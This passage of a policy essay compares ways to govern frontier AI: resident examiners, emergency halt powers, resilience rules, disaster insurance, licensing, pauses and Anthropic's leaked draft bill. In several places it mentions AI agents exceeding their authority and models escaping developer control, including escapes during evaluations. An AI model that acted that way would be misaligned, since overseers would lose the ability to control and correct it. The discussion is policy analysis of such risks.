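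A company that shelves a public release can still use the model internally, where an agent that exceeds its authority can also do harm. ARI, Mehta and Thomas would all cover internal use. The American AI Security Act might have missed such an agent, because its reviews would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An agent can exceed its authority without being unusually good at any of those.

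OpenAI alone bore the financial cost of the decision, and a rival with the same test result could have released its own model and taken OpenAI's customers. The best argument for giving a supervisor power over releases is that a careful company loses less business to its rivals when they all have to meet the same standard.

Such a power needs limits because withholding a model also deprives people of its benefits. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This evidence may be hard to provide for a new kind of danger, but the 72 hours would give officials some time to look for it.

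### Capture, discretion and scarce expertise

Resident examiners are especially exposed to regulatory capture, because after years inside a company they may come to share its views or hope for a job there. Hughes would move lead examiners to another company after three years, instead of the five the OCC allows. ARI would also rotate its teams and restrict moves between government and industry. Mehta would require officials to wait before joining a developer and to disclose their private meetings with companies.

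Rotating examiners between companies means they spend more of their time learning. If an examiner needs a year to understand a company, a three-year posting leaves two years of informed work and a five-year posting leaves four. Staggering the moves would help, since a team of 12 on three-year postings would lose only four people a year. A separate test team also protects against examiners becoming too close to a company, because its members compare all the companies and don't work alongside any one company's staff.

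The same problem is worse for an industry body, because the companies help to run it. Thomas would have independent members outnumber the others on its board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, yet critics still find FINRA lenient. The agency's power to step in is therefore a more important safeguard than the board's independent majority.

The opposite danger is that a supervisor uses its discretion too aggressively or for political ends. Examiners need some freedom to decide what to investigate, because companies can prepare for a fixed checklist. But an official who can hold back a product worth billions could also punish a company for its politics. To guard against this, Mehta would limit how the government can use the reports it receives, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the system expire unless Congress renews it. ARI's blueprint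 would expire after nine years.

Thomas argues that formal independence no longer protects a federal agency, because the president can now remove its leaders at will. He would instead rely on the industry body's board, which alone could remove its members. That would protect the people who write the rules, but the supervising agency would still answer to the president and could veto candidates for the board.

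A shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. He prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested how products fail. ARI proposes hiring through a national laboratory that can offer better pay than most agencies. It would let accredited private firms take over some of the work later, but only in fields with enough competent firms. Developers would pay into a common fund instead of paying the firms directly. Two firms would examine each risk, and the government would eventually choose one of them.

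Deadlines make the shortage of testers more serious. Both ARI's scenario and the American AI Security Act let a company go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so that an agency can't block a model by doing nothing. But an agency with too few testers would let through models it had barely examined. If it could properly test six models a year and companies submitted ten, four would get through with little scrutiny. Companies might also learn to submit models when the testers were busiest. A fairer rule would let the agency extend the deadline for its riskiest cases and require it to publish how many reviews it failed to finish.

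## Requiring resilience instead of prohibiting activities

Any scheme for holding back dangerous models depends on someone recognising the danger in time. Some writers would rather assume that testers will sometimes miss it. They favour resilience-based oversight, meaning rules that require firms to show they can withstand and recover from shocks, without listing forbidden activities. Their argument runs roughly like this:

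1. Nobody can list every dangerous use of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. Capabilities spread, so restricting the best models only buys time.
3. A rule that relies on keeping certain uses or models out of reach will therefore fail sooner or later.
4. So the rules should make sure that society survives the failure.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the first premise with scam emails in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling a product or running a scam. This makes it hard to build a ban on helping scammers into the model, but an email filter can catch the scam whoever wrote it.

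The second premise depends on how closely open models follow closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at a few months, and AISI estimated it at under a year for hacking ability. If a government blocked a dangerous closed model, criminals might still be able to download a similar open one within a year.

Both premises are fairly strong, but the conclusion also requires that society can survive the shock with tolerable harm. If it can't, the eventual failure of prohibitions is bad news but doesn't support the conclusion. The second premise also gives some support to short prohibitions, because defenders may need only a few months.

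### What the rules would require

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful models. They think nonproliferation makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on a few companies and a failure at one can hurt everybody. They would rather spread defensive tools widely, including open models, and have companies report incidents.

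Their optimism depends on AI transforming the economy over decades, which they expect because organisations adopt new tools slowly. That would leave time to build defences. But attackers can adopt new tools without waiting for an organisation to approve the purchase. In spring 2026, banks had to start strengthening their systems within weeks of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

Another version changes whom the rules cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, instead of models that exceed some amount of training compute. This suits a period of rapid change because the rules would still cover a company if a better harness made its model more dangerous without adding any training compute. Resilience also depends largely on what companies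 do, such as rehearsing a shutdown or keeping spare staff. The main gap is small firms, since a start-up with ten employees could fine-tune a downloaded model into something dangerous while spending far less than the threshold.

Under a third approach, familiar from medicines and aircraft, a company may sell a product but must then watch for problems, report them and fix them. The FRONTIER Act contains a version of this. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, companies would have to report several kinds of incident even if nobody was harmed, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model's escape from its developer's control. Officials could therefore learn from near misses. But the same analysis points out that they could act only on large events, so they might have no power to prevent another escape even after a developer had five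 in a year.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A supervisor who wants firms to survive a shock needs some idea of how large it could be. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that the provider restores service within 168 hours.

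Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. The government spends $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

Requiring resilience could partly fill a gap in AI stress testing, which has no loss model like the Fed's. Insurers already have to consider what a large cyberattack would cost, and that cost doesn't depend much on whether AI helped the attackers. Carpenter and colleagues add that writing the scenarios would be useful even if the estimates were poor, because people who think through a disaster also think of ways to prevent it.

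They accept that AI disasters could be much larger than terrorist attacks and could trigger one another, and they think underwriting would calm exaggerated fears. That seems only partly right, because an actuary can make the estimate of the loss more rigorous, but the exercise assumes the disaster happens and doesn't estimate how likely it is. A fair premium depends on both the size of the loss and its probability. For a loss of $240 billion, the expected cost is $240 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Sensible people could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

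Someone must also be able to pay for the damage. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. They hope the bonds would also push developers towards tougher safety standards. The bonds might do so, but payouts cannot undo deaths, and investors would need the same probability estimates that are currently missing.

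### The case for stopping things first

The main argument against relying on resilience is that capital can absorb only losses that money can repair, and no other buffer works for the rest. Recovery can also be too slow. If institutions need a year to adapt to each advance and a new one comes every five months, they will never catch up.

Supporters of licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer. If a test is inconclusive, the model stays off the market until the developer has better evidence. This is a reasonable way to treat uncertainty when a wrong approval could kill a great many people and a wrong refusal delays a product by a few months. It also gives developers, who know most about their models, a reason to share what they know. Members of Congress have proposed versions of this idea. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 Senate bill,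 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A later bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to disclose information about their systems before deployment. MIRI, a research institute that fears human extinction from AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for stronger oversight in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

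A licence doesn't help much with a danger that appears after approval, such as a new jailbreak. A government needs the power to quickly halt a model that is already in use. Waiting for proof of danger makes sense if the harm would be small or reversible, but if it would be large and irreversible, proof may come only after the harm is done.

People who want a pause think both powers could come too late. A model might escape during training or testing, before its developer has applied for any licence. Models already escaped during evaluations in July 2026. An order to halt would not stop a system that nobody can switch off. Resilience also depends on learning from failures, which requires surviving the first one. On this view, developers should stop building more capable models until someone knows how to control them. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable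 and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for something close to this, a court order forbidding further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

Even if the danger is loss of control, the spread of capabilities makes a pause hard to sustain. A pause in one country gives foreign developers time to catch up, and they may need only months. An effective pause would therefore need an international agreement and some way to check what large data centres are doing.

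### Software flaws and biological weapons

If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, the damage is usually limited because an organisation can isolate its network and restore its records. However, it cannot undo the theft of data, and a hospital outage can kill patients.

How quickly a bank recovers depends on how many flaws it can repair each week. The bank in the earlier example can repair 25 a week, normally learns of 20, and has a backlog of 180 after a month-long wave. If an equally large wave begins 20 weeks after the first one ends, which is about one doubling time for hacking ability, the bank still has 80 flaws to repair. The second wave raises the backlog to 260, which takes a year to clear. A bank that can repair 50 a week starts the second wave with no backlog.

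Defenders can also get the capability first, as they did when Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations. Suppose such a group finds 2,000 serious flaws and can repair 100 a week. If an equally capable open model appears after 17 weeks, 300 flaws remain for attackers to use. The group would have needed three more weeks to repair them. Temporarily restricting the model therefore makes the resilience strategy work better, if defenders use the time.

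The American government has not used the resilience strategy especially well. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* reports that the executive order of June 2026 told officials to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. By mid-August, officials had cut the project back to sorting reports and removing duplicates before passing the reports to an existing system, according to the law firm's September update (Faegre Drinker 2026). Advocates of resilience can't be blamed for that, but their strategy depends on institutions doing their work well.

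Suppose a model helps someone make a contagious biological weapon. The damage has no limit set in advance. If the attacker infects ten people, infections double every week and nobody notices for six weeks, 640 people have the disease when the outbreak is detected. The world's health agencies hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. In 2020 it took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country. Even if the agencies met their goal, unchecked growth would turn 640 infections into about 13 million in those 100 days.

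Quarantine and masks would slow the spread, and noticing the outbreak a week earlier would halve the total, so resilience is still worth paying for. But it can't reverse the deaths that still occur. Giving defenders the model first also helps less than it does with software, because they can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a patch and may not know which disease to prepare for.

A defender of resilience can reply that an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, and that models have not yet removed those obstacles. In Anthropic's trial with biology experts, Claude Opus 4.6 still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse orders for dangerous sequences, which would help no matter which model the attacker used. That is a good policy, but it is still a prohibition, applied to DNA instead of AI.

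Resilience should be the main defense for software, with short restrictions to give defenders a head start. Restrictions matter more for contagious weapons, and it would be reckless to wait until a test has proved the danger beyond doubt.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Many proposals combine the two approaches by leaving developers free until something goes wrong. They differ on what counts as going wrong and who can then act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two company plans from the same month. OpenAI's plan would not let an outside evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

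Anthropic later circulated a more cautious bill in Congress, and *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's underlying framework would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The framework therefore combines the company-based approach with a model-based one.

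Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes when the government could block a model under the bill. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal court for an order.

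*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a provision requiring the judge to decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a post by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin adds that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

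Under Anthropic's draft, a failed test would therefore only be evidence in a court case and would not be enough to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop a model with an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The act also relies on licensed evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

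Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gives a respectable argument for the court when he says that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry, because export controls forced it to suspend access to two models from 12 June until 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Bullock, who calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but too weak, agrees that a president could use a broad shutdown power against a company he disliked. The draft would also let a court halt a model that only the developer's own staff use, which Zvi considers a big improvement on earlier rules.

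But the word "imminent" creates a problem for the biological example. A model might be able to help make a weapon for months before anyone asked it to, and during that time the government would struggle to show that an attack was imminent. By the time the government could show this, the attacker might no longer need the model. In the software example, the problem is the size of the threshold, since the harm may come from hundreds of attacks that are each too small to reach it. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed reached $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. That includes the break-in at Hugging Face. Cimino says the draft would require a developer to report such an escape, but a report alone would not stop it.

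Cimino compares the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Zvi replies that workplace accidents are an ordinary risk, while a mistake with a frontier model may be permanent, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards. Zvi's rule is better for irreversible harm, as long as the order expires quickly unless a judge renews it. ARI's blueprint, with its 72-hour limit, comes close to this.

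The draft would also prevent states from filling the gap. Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Yet Anthropic (2026) had argued in its June framework that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the provisions on state law and to propose requirements for evaluators.

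### When a failed test amounts to a ban

A restriction imposed after a failed test isn't a ban if the developer can fix the fault and try again. If a company's shutdown drill takes 26 minutes instead of 15, it can change who has authority to act and repeat the drill the next week. But if nobody knows how to pass the test, it is effectively a ban until the science improves. The eight states' demand for adequate safeguards could be a fixable requirement or an effective ban, depending on what a court accepted as adequate.

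The pass mark alone can determine whether a resilience requirement amounts to a prohibition. Suppose a developer must show with 95% confidence that its agent causes serious harm in less than a stated share of tasks. The table assumes that no run causes serious harm and that each run costs $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range.

| Harm allowed | Clean runs needed | Cost |
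|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 299 | $50,000 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 task in 10 million | about 30 million | $5 billion |

A large developer could easily afford the second test, but a university probably couldn't. The third would exclude almost everyone, even developers whose agents were perfectly safe. Legislators might still want a limit that strict for biological weapons, but they would need evidence other than repeated runs, such as proof that the model never learned the relevant biology.

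A resilience requirement can also be a ban. For example, a rule could require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour. A company that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but no developer of an open-weight model could, however harmless the model was. Narayanan and Kapoor want open models available to defenders, so they would have to oppose this rule, even though many people would describe it as resilience.
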